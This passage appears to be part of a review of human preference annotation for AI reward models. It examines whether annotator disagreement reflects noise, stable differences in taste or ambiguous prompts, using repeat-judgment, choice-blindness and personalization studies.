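| Noise: errors around one better response | 70% self-agreement | A clear majority of about 82% emerges | Ceiling stays at 82% | Little change | Errors remain on each criterion |
| Noise: toss-ups between equal responses | 70% self-agreement | Split stays near 50–50 | Ceiling stays at 70% | Little change | Small or random differences on each criterion |
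| Pluralism: two stable camps | 100% self-agreement | Split stays near 50–50 | Ceiling rises to 100% | Little change | Camps still differ about what is good |
| Conflict between objectives: two fixed sets of weights | 100% self-agreement | Split stays near 50–50 | Ceiling rises to 100% | Agreement rises only if the context settles the weights | Near-total agreement on each criterion, with different winners |
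| Underspecification: two readings of the prompt | 100% if people keep the same reading; 70% if they pick one afresh | Split stays near 50–50 | Ceiling is 100% or 70%, for the same reason | Agreement rises towards 100% | Agreement rises if the criterion settles the reading |

No single column in the table separates all the explanations. High self-agreement would count against noise, but it could reflect a settled taste, a fixed weighting of criteria or a habit of reading vague prompts in one way. Adding annotators can show whether a pair has a clear majority, but not why opinion is evenly split. Real datasets probably contain several of these causes, so their results will usually fall between the figures in the table.

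Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical model for such mixtures in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The model attributes variation in labels to item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies, differences in interpretation and fluctuations within one person. They tested it on 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

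The results depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus, items varied much more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When they counted cases in which people later rejected their own label, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. The same labels can therefore suggest either that the questions are hard or that people differ. The estimates of how much people vary are rough because there were only four annotators, and the study tested judgments about inferences between sentences, not preferences. Still, it shows that a second round of judgments can reveal much more than an agreement rate alone.

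### Two published estimates

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' agreement rate of 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound, and so concludes that its model's remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs and not from limited capacity. However, the labels are majority votes of three experts, and with that agreement rate, the highest achievable accuracy in predicting such votes could be anywhere from 71.4 to about 92 percent. The model's accuracy is 65.7 percent, so it may be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points below that limit.

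The paper's conclusion would be right if the data resembled the all-or-nothing dataset. Many pairs may have been nearly tied, because the researchers removed reports with obvious faults and kept only the two best for each question. But the published agreement figures are not enough to confirm this. The experts' unanimity rate of 57.8 percent is almost exactly what the agreement rate implies for three judges, so it adds little information. A fourth judgment on each pair would help.

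Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, make the opposite assumption. They asked 203 travel experts to compare AI-written itineraries and collected three judgments on each of 1,468 pairs. The experts could choose route A, route B or neither, and two experts agreed 71.69 percent of the time. The researchers assumed that each pair has a true answer, which each expert gives with the same probability *r*, and that errors fall equally on the two other options. Two experts then agree with probability

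r² + (1 − r)² / 2

Setting this equal to 0.7169 gives *r* ≈ 0.839. The researchers call this figure, about 84 percent, the human reliability ceiling. In effect, they assume a steady-majority dataset with a third option.

As a check, Qu and colleagues calculated how often all three experts should agree under this model. They got about 59 percent, and the observed rate was 59.0 percent. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only two options the agreement rate would completely determine how often all three agree. With a third option, it also depends on how often all three give different answers, which is about 3 percent of the time. The check therefore tests only whether the model correctly predicts how often that happens.

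A very different population would pass the same check. Suppose experts agree unanimously on 48 percent of pairs. On the other 52 percent, 5 percent of experts say "neither" and the rest split evenly between the two routes. Agreement is then 71.6 percent, almost exactly the observed rate, and all three experts agree on about 59 percent of pairs. But the best model can predict one expert's answer only 73 percent of the time, rather than 84 percent, and more than half the pairs have no true answer.

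The researchers' scoring system agreed with the experts on 60.3 percent of pairs. They also used *r* to estimate that it matched the true answer on 68.9 percent, or about 82 percent of the human ceiling. Their formula applies to labels from individual experts, but they measured the 60.3 percent against majority votes. Under their noise model, if the true answer is always one of the two routes, the majority vote would be right on about 98 percent of the pairs they kept, so the correction should raise the result only to about 61 percent.

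### Estimating a ceiling from few labels

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It calculates the ceiling in several ways, rather than relying on one noise model, and accepts only conclusions that hold for all of them. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, contains about 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each, so it is about as sparsely annotated as many preference datasets.

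The method starts by extending the ceiling formula for a single annotator's label to more than two options. The lowest possible error on a text is one minus the share of people who choose its most popular label. Inoshita estimates these shares directly from the votes, which tends to understate the lowest possible error. He also estimates them with statistical methods that allow for the small number of votes. He splits each text's annotators into two groups and uses one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model, so that quirks in the same few labels don't influence both numbers.

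For texts sorted into seven emotion categories, the direct estimate of the lowest possible error was 25.8 percent, and the highest estimate was 39.1 percent. The main classifier's actual error was 38.8 percent, well above the direct estimate but slightly below the highest one, which should have been impossible if that estimate were correct. Across all the methods, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38 to 103 percent. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error is irreducible.

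Irony labels are closer to preference labels because they have only two options. With nearly five annotators per text, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 20.6 to 26.1 percent after an adjustment for how common the label was. Correcting for annotators who sometimes answer at random reduced the conservative estimate to 13.9 percent. That correction is less reliable for preferences, because someone with a consistent but unusual taste can look like a careless annotator.

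Inoshita stresses that each ceiling applies to a particular group of annotators, set of instructions, context and list of labels. Changing any of these can change the ceiling, even if the model stays the same. The noise correction also requires a record of who gave each label. One of the four datasets had no annotator identifiers, so he could report only its uncorrected ceiling.

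## Studies in which the same person judges twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to show people the same pair twice, but few researchers do this. In the closest test for preferences between AI answers, ten people chose the same answer both times on 68 percent of pairs. That rate is low enough for noise to explain much of the disagreement between annotators, but the sample was tiny and the pairs were unusual.

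### How self-agreement limits agreement with others

Suppose Ana has an 80 percent chance of picking the blunt reply to the panicking user each time she judges afresh. She will pick the blunt reply twice 64 percent of the time and the warm reply twice 4 percent of the time, so her self-agreement is 68 percent. She has a clear and lasting preference for the blunt reply, yet she contradicts herself on about a third of repeats.

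Now suppose Ben leans the other way and picks the blunt reply only 20 percent of the time. His self-agreement is also 68 percent, but he and Ana agree with each other just 32 percent of the time. In general, if two people pick response A with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and all their judgments are independent, then

average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Noise usually lowers both how often annotators agree with one another and how often they agree with themselves, but the gap between the two rates comes only from stable differences between people. If annotators agree with one another on 70 percent of pairs and with themselves on 80 percent, 20 of the 30 points of disagreement come from variation within each person and 10 from stable differences. These include differences in taste and in how each person consistently reads a vague instruction.

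If people judge independently, on average they agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others, because the difference between the two rates is an average of squares and can't be negative. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so if they judged independently, their self-agreement must have been at least that high.

### Ten people who judged again after three days

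Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, one answer drew on notes about the participant's life and habits, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer chosen again | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit on prediction accuracy |
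|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% | 71% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% | 80% |

The intervals treat all the repeats as independent, but the repeats came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Strong preferences look more stable than slight ones, but a gap of this size would appear about one time in six if strength made no difference.

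The last column applies the ceiling formula to one person's repeated choices instead of the choices of different annotators. For all pairs, the upper limit is (1 + √0.36) / 2, or 80 percent. Even a model with complete information about a person's tastes could not correctly predict more than that share of the person's choices. Sampling error alone could put the limit anywhere from 68 to 87 percent.

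The paper compares its reward model's 72.8 percent accuracy on strong preferences with the 73.9 percent retest rate and describes the model as approaching human consistency. But the upper limit for strong preferences is about 85 percent, so the model could still improve by up to 12 points.

Some of the changes may have been small. All 75 first judgments named a winner, but the second time participants could also answer "about the same", which seems to count as a change. In the full study, 18 percent of judgments were ties. If the second judgments included the same share, more than half of the 24 changes were from a winner to "about the same", and people who named a winner both times named the same one about 83 percent of the time.

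The pairs were also unusual because an AI model had picked, for each participant, the 15 pairs in 100 where the personal notes made the most substantial difference. Participants were therefore largely judging how much an assistant should use what it knows about them, and many may have had no settled view on that. They were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted, but they did have to imagine themselves back in a past situation. One question in the dataset was about when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon, and that afternoon had probably passed by the time the participant judged the answers.

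The 68 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary preference data. Self-agreement on the InstructGPT pairs was probably higher, since even different contractors agreed with each other more than 68 percent of the time.

### Repeat judgments on other tasks

For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that report self-agreement. More than half of these concern machine translation. Where the interval between judgments is known, annotators mostly judged items again within the same session, so they may have remembered their answers. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that people were less consistent after longer ones.

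The researchers then asked 16 crowdworkers to label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. None of the tasks involved preferences between AI answers, but unlike the memory study, the experiment measured both kinds of agreement on the same items.

| Task | Agreement with others | Self-agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
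| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 points |

People disagreed with one another on 33.3 percent of labels and with their own earlier labels on 25.8 percent. Variation within each person therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the disagreement. That share may not hold for typical items, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They also acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from inattention.

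The gap is largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually regard as more objective than judging offensiveness. Annotators may have had different but consistent ideas of what "follows from" means. Stable differences in taste are unlikely to explain the gap on this task.

*Consistency is Key* proposes using the two rates together to diagnose disagreement. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, they probably hold different perspectives. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. To test this, two researchers labelled each item straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their labels did not explain the agreement rates, but the test was weak because they often disagreed about the labels, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The two rates can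 therefore show how much disagreement comes from within each person, but not yet why it arises.

People can be more consistent when the question is more precise. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar two AI answers were, on a five-point scale with a written definition for each point. Each annotator rated three pairs a second time with the answers in reverse order. Of the 24 repeat ratings, 16 matched the first exactly for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning, and none differed by more than one point. Matching exactly on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same answer from a pair twice. But the annotators gave the repeat ratings in the same round, after as few as 12 other items, so they may have remembered their first ratings.

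### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two older ideas that may explain why people contradict themselves even when they aren't careless. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

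The other idea is that people construct many preferences on the spot, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995. The same person may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating. People also choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. If Ana picks the blunt reply when thinking about deadlines and the warm one when thinking about stress, both choices reflect something she cares about, unlike choices that come from a non-attitude.

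Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies in conversation, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers looked for cases where the same person had scored two similar items, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

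Neither figure measures self-disagreement in the sense used above. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical prompts and identical responses. In most of the others, the person had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and those answers may have deserved different scores. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs it includes. Under the same thresholds, 54.9 percent of a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

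The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent in meaning, but expected people to score the two prompts differently in the other four. In one of those four, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second for an account of them injuring one over several days. According to the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also thought more harmful.

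The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 16.7 percent of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.

In the best-known example, from PRISM, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the user scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is one of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

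The 57 percent is a share of the 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Identical cases with steady scores were excluded, so the figure does not show that more than half of all preference labels reflect no real preference. The researchers also classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

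Scores may also be less stable than choices. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The annotator might still have preferred that answer to a particular alternative both times, which would have left the preference label unchanged.

In the paper, removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Here, though, consistency is judged by how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random groups of prompts scored by the same person. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, and someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could count as inconsistent.

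More consistent annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers interpret this as evidence that inconsistent judgments tend to be more permissive. But scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link.

The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The choice of annotators therefore affects which prompts count as harmful, but these reversals don't show whether the more consistent half gives better verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

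### Swapped choices that people did not notice

Another line of research tests whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. In a 2005 experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. They missed about 87 percent of the swaps at the time and gave reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

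Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with AI preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. After half of their choices, they saw a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent, confidence interval 86 to 94 percent), the participant wrote an explanation without pointing out the swap.

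One participant chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The screen then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

Participants could miss a swap and still have a preference. The screen showed only one response, so to notice a swap they had to remember the text they had chosen, which is harder than preferring it when both responses are in view. Some may also have noticed something odd and said nothing. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the participant's explanation fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though the screen showed the other one. In 42 it fitted the response on the screen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell.

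Wu would have had to show people the original pairs again to find out whether their preferences were stable, and the paper lists this as future work. Ordinary annotation systems record a choice as soon as the person makes it, so the 91 percent figure also does not mean that most labels are wrong. The experiment is more troubling for developers who ask annotators to explain their choices, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they did not make.

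Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1 percent of the time, which is lower than the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If chance agreement is one half, 56.1 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.12. Wu suggests that many of the labels may be unstable. However, Wu's participants were not the people who gave the original labels, so lasting differences between the two groups could also have lowered the agreement.

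### Weak preferences and inattention

Defenders of standard reward models can accept much of this evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model is a *random-utility model*, one that already treats each choice as partly random. Ana chooses blunt replies 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.4. On this view, her inconsistency indicates how strongly she prefers blunt replies, and enough labels will make it possible to estimate that strength.

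Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, but they object that a random-utility model cannot distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on the wording or order of the responses. The first problem seems manageable, because a margin of zero correctly describes people who have no preference between two responses and pick at random. The second is more serious, because someone who tends to pick the response on the left will look consistent whenever the layout stays the same. Collecting more labels in the same way will then reinforce the bias, so a repeat test should reverse the order, as Qiu and colleagues did.

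Inattention is a simpler explanation, with a different remedy. Better pay, shorter tasks and attention checks can reduce careless mistakes, but they cannot make a person care more about the difference between two similar answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, although passing a check does not prove that someone read every item carefully. If strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, that would be evidence against inattention as the main cause, because random lapses should affect both about equally. The memory study included only ten people, too few to settle this.

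*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by having them label the same pair twice, on the assumption that a committed annotator will rarely change their answer. This check doesn't penalize people for unusual tastes, but a developer who penalized every changed answer would also penalize careful people who saw little difference between the responses.

Studies of moral judgment show what a larger test could look like. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,410 people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions with up to three days between them. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. If people change their answers as often within a session as between sessions, the cause is probably momentary noise. If they change mainly between sessions, their views or circumstances may have shifted.

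An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), ran for up to ten sessions and repeated three choices on which almost everyone would agree and three on which people would differ. AI developers could do the same with preference pairs, repeating some in which one response is clearly better and some in which the two are close. If several annotators judged each pair twice, developers could measure both self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement on the same pairs, and calculate how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

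## Studies in which several people judge the same pair

When researchers read disputed pairs closely, they usually find a difference in length, tone or interpretation that could explain the dispute. Some overstate the evidence by concluding that most disagreement is not noise. Models given a person's past choices usually predict that person's other choices only a few percentage points better than models given no information about the person. Using someone's age, gender or country typically improves predictions by about one point or less.

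### What people disagree about

In the most detailed study of disputed pairs, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets from 2024. In MultiPref, 189 people labelled about 10,000 pairs, with four people judging each pair. They could prefer a response slightly or significantly, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 workers in the United States covered 12,000 pairs, with three to five people per pair. They scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

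They called a pair *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were diverging, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

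To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories.

| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
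| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Task underspecification | Told to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | One response contains false or broken content | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a strangely typed sum | 4% | 4% |
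| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways to reject the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to about 160 percent because many pairs fell into more than one category. The percentages are also imprecise. Even if they are based on all 100 pairs from each dataset, a category found in 20 percent of the sample could plausibly cover between 13 and 29 percent of diverging pairs.

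### Why noise remains possible

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

Noise alone could explain the number of diverging pairs. Suppose one response in every pair is better, and each of four annotators independently picks the worse one 12 percent of the time. All four then agree on only 60 percent of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴ ≈ 0.60), so mistakes alone produce disagreement on 40 percent of pairs, which is close to the MultiPref figure.

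The argument that these disagreements aren't noise therefore depends on the categories, which the researchers assigned by reading the responses, without asking the annotators the reasons for their choices. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or layout, even when everyone agrees which is better. Because the researchers categorized only diverging pairs, we don't know whether these differences are more common in disputed pairs than in undisputed ones. If verbosity differed just as noticeably in 40 percent of undisputed pairs, the table's verbosity figures would do very little to explain the disagreement.

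Asking the annotators might not have resolved this either, because most people in Wu's choice-swapping experiment readily explained choices they had not made.

Even the researchers who devised the categories often disagreed about which ones applied. Three of them independently categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset. When a match required exactly the same set of categories, their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A measure that gave credit for partial matches was somewhat higher, at 0.68 and 0.62.

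We also can't tell from a category whether a label was noisy. When one response contains a false claim, two annotators may disagree because one of them missed it, and that person might well choose differently on a second reading. With verbosity, someone who barely cares whether an answer has 53 words or 356 may choose almost at random, and any resulting disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Since the categories overlap, a pair with both a factual error and a difference in length also counts towards the share that verbosity influences.

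The definition of a diverging pair also excludes pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or declared a tie. Noise should be most common on these pairs, since slight preferences seemed less stable than strong ones in the small memory study described in the previous section. The conclusion that most disagreement is not noise therefore applies at best to the sharper disagreements.

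The best evidence for the researchers' view is the number of pairs with significant preferences in both directions. These make up over a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and more than 60 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Near-indifference cannot easily explain them, but careless reading could. Also, the HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response on its own, so they never said that one was much better than the other. Having the same annotators judge these pairs again would show whether their preferences are stable.

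### When both answers are acceptable

People can also disagree about a pair without objecting to each other's choices. Suppose Ana and Ben each think that both the blunt reply and the warm reply to the panicking user are fine. If the interface only lets them pick the better reply, they can't record this, so each looks for some small reason to choose. If each choice is effectively a coin toss, they will disagree half the time. Such pairs could account for all of the disagreement in the all-or-nothing dataset described earlier, without anyone holding values that others reject.

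In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge AI responses without a forced choice between them. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked three responses as acceptable or not acceptable and briefly explained why. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses had majority acceptance. On 21 prompts only one response did, and on the remaining prompt none did.

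One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A system that kept only the most popular response would discard the second, even though most participants accepted it.

Participants could accept any number of the three responses in each set, so their ratings allow a rough estimate of how often a forced choice would hide this kind of overlap.

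| Responses accepted | Number of times |
|---|---|
| All three | 85 |
| Two | 140 |
| One | 90 |
| None | 6 |

If these participants had instead compared two of the three responses, chosen at random, they would have found both acceptable in 41 percent of comparisons and neither acceptable in 11 percent. They could have chosen by acceptability alone in only the other 48 percent, where they would have found exactly one response acceptable.

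Some of the other 52 percent would have reflected consistent preferences rather than noise. Ana, for example, could accept both replies and still prefer the blunt one every time. But a mild preference between two acceptable answers is very different from a conflict of values, and an ordinary preference label is the same in both cases.

The 79 percent figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each person had accepted each response with that probability, regardless of its content, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. Participants' written explanations suggest that they did read the responses, but the 79 percent figure does not show that particular groups favoured particular answers.

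The prompts and instructions also limit how far the result applies to preference data in general. Chua and colleagues drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had an AI model write prompts where cultural, religious, linguistic or regional background might affect what people found acceptable. They told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they expected disagreement, which may have encouraged leniency. People would probably accept fewer competing answers to an arithmetic question. The researchers describe the study as a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate of opinion in Malaysia.

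### Datasets that record who judged

If stable differences between people cause much of the disagreement, information about a person should make their choices easier to predict. To test this, researchers need datasets that link each judgment to the person who made it.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four opening responses on a sliding scale, which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about a controversial subject and two about anything at all, so PRISM contains more contentious topics than most preference data.

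Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving each an average rating between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so many people thought it very important and many others thought it hardly mattered.

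No model came close to being everyone's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

PRISM can't provide an ordinary inter-annotator agreement rate, because each participant wrote their own prompts. The researchers did find small groups of participants who happened to ask the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants within such groups still had different preferences, but they had not necessarily seen the same responses.

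People can give different ratings without having different preferences. *PEARL* (2026) reports that participants' average ratings of the same model had a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model they agreed on most. The paper treats this as confirmation that people evaluate the same output very differently. However, the participants were rating answers to different prompts, and some people give higher scores than others.

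Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured the effect of such rating habits by training a generic reward model on PRISM and then adjusting its predictions for how generously each person scored and how much of the scale they used. The typical error fell 8.6 percent, from 25.5 to 23.3 points, but accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 68.3 percent. This was expected, because shifting or stretching a person's scale does not change which of two responses gets the higher score. Some of the variation in PRISM ratings is therefore unrelated to which response people prefer.

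*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Ten labels distinguish a large majority from an even split much more reliably than three do.

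Zhang, Milli and colleagues also changed the responses. Preference datasets usually contain several independent answers from one or more models, and these tend to express similar values. When a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, for example, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, the dataset will not record that anyone wanted it. To avoid this, the researchers had a model write several answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values.

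Researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of a model's four answers reflected traditional values or an emphasis on economic and physical security.

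Ordinary preference data may therefore understate how much people's values differ, because annotators rarely get to choose between answers that express different values. This fits the finding that verbosity and format are prominent sources of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Community Alignment has the opposite bias, because its responses are meant to divide people. The causes of disagreement depend on which responses people see, so no single breakdown of those causes will hold for every dataset.

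### How much it helps to know the person

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can learn individual tastes. The benchmark includes 723 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept prompts that an AI model classified as having potential for personalization, and pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. A model is typically given 5 to 15 of a person's choices and then predicts others.

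The next table shows accuracy on the PRISM part of this benchmark. The judges are general-purpose language models that receive information about the person in their instructions. The reward models have also trained on many other people's choices. Where Ryan and colleagues tried several ways of using past choices, the table gives the best result. The last row comes from *P-GenRM*, in which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a generic reward model with a personalized one they designed.

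| Model | Study | No information | Demographics | Past choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 8 billion parameters | Ryan and colleagues | 52.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Judge, 70 billion | Ryan and colleagues | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Judge, 8 billion | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 52.0% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| Judge, 70 billion | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 54.0% | 54.2% | 57.1% |
| Reward model, 8 billion | Ryan and colleagues | 64.3% | — | 63.1% |
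| Reward model, 70 billion | Ryan and colleagues | 63.5% | — | 64.0% |
| Reward model, 8 billion | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 63.3% | — | 65.3% |

Past choices raised these judges' accuracy by 2.4 to 4.2 points, while demographic information changed it by −0.5 to +1.3 points. But the smallest judge that Ryan and colleagues tested, with 3 billion parameters, gained 3.3 points from demographics and less than one point from past choices.

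People's own statements about what they want seem more useful than their demographics for predicting their judgments. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge on a separate sample from PRISM, accuracy was 62.4 percent with no information about the person, 63.3 percent with demographics, and 66.2 percent when o3 wrote a short profile of the person and also saw their stated style requirements and priorities. Raj also found that background explains little about how people rate. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was clearly related to people's rating habits, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in one of them.

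The generic reward models in the table had no information about individual people, yet they did better than all the judges that were given a person's past choices. Much of what a judge learns from one person's history may therefore be what people in PRISM like in general. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, adding a person's history to a reward model that had already learned these general preferences changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +0.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

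*P-GenRM* improved on a generic reward model by 2 points. Its accuracy rose to 68.1 percent when it scored each pair repeatedly and drew on the preferences of similar users. Not all of this gain comes from information about the user, because P-GenRM, unlike the generic model, also writes out its reasoning and a scoring guide before scoring a pair. But some of it probably does, because accuracy fell to 57.7 percent when P-GenRM relied only on scoring guides based on eight similar users.

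The gains on Chatbot Arena were larger but less certain. P-GenRM scored 72.7 percent there, against 67.2 percent for a generic reward model, and reached 75.9 percent with repeated scoring. Ryan and colleagues found that adding personal information to a generic reward model raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Their test set for Chatbot Arena contained only 89 people.

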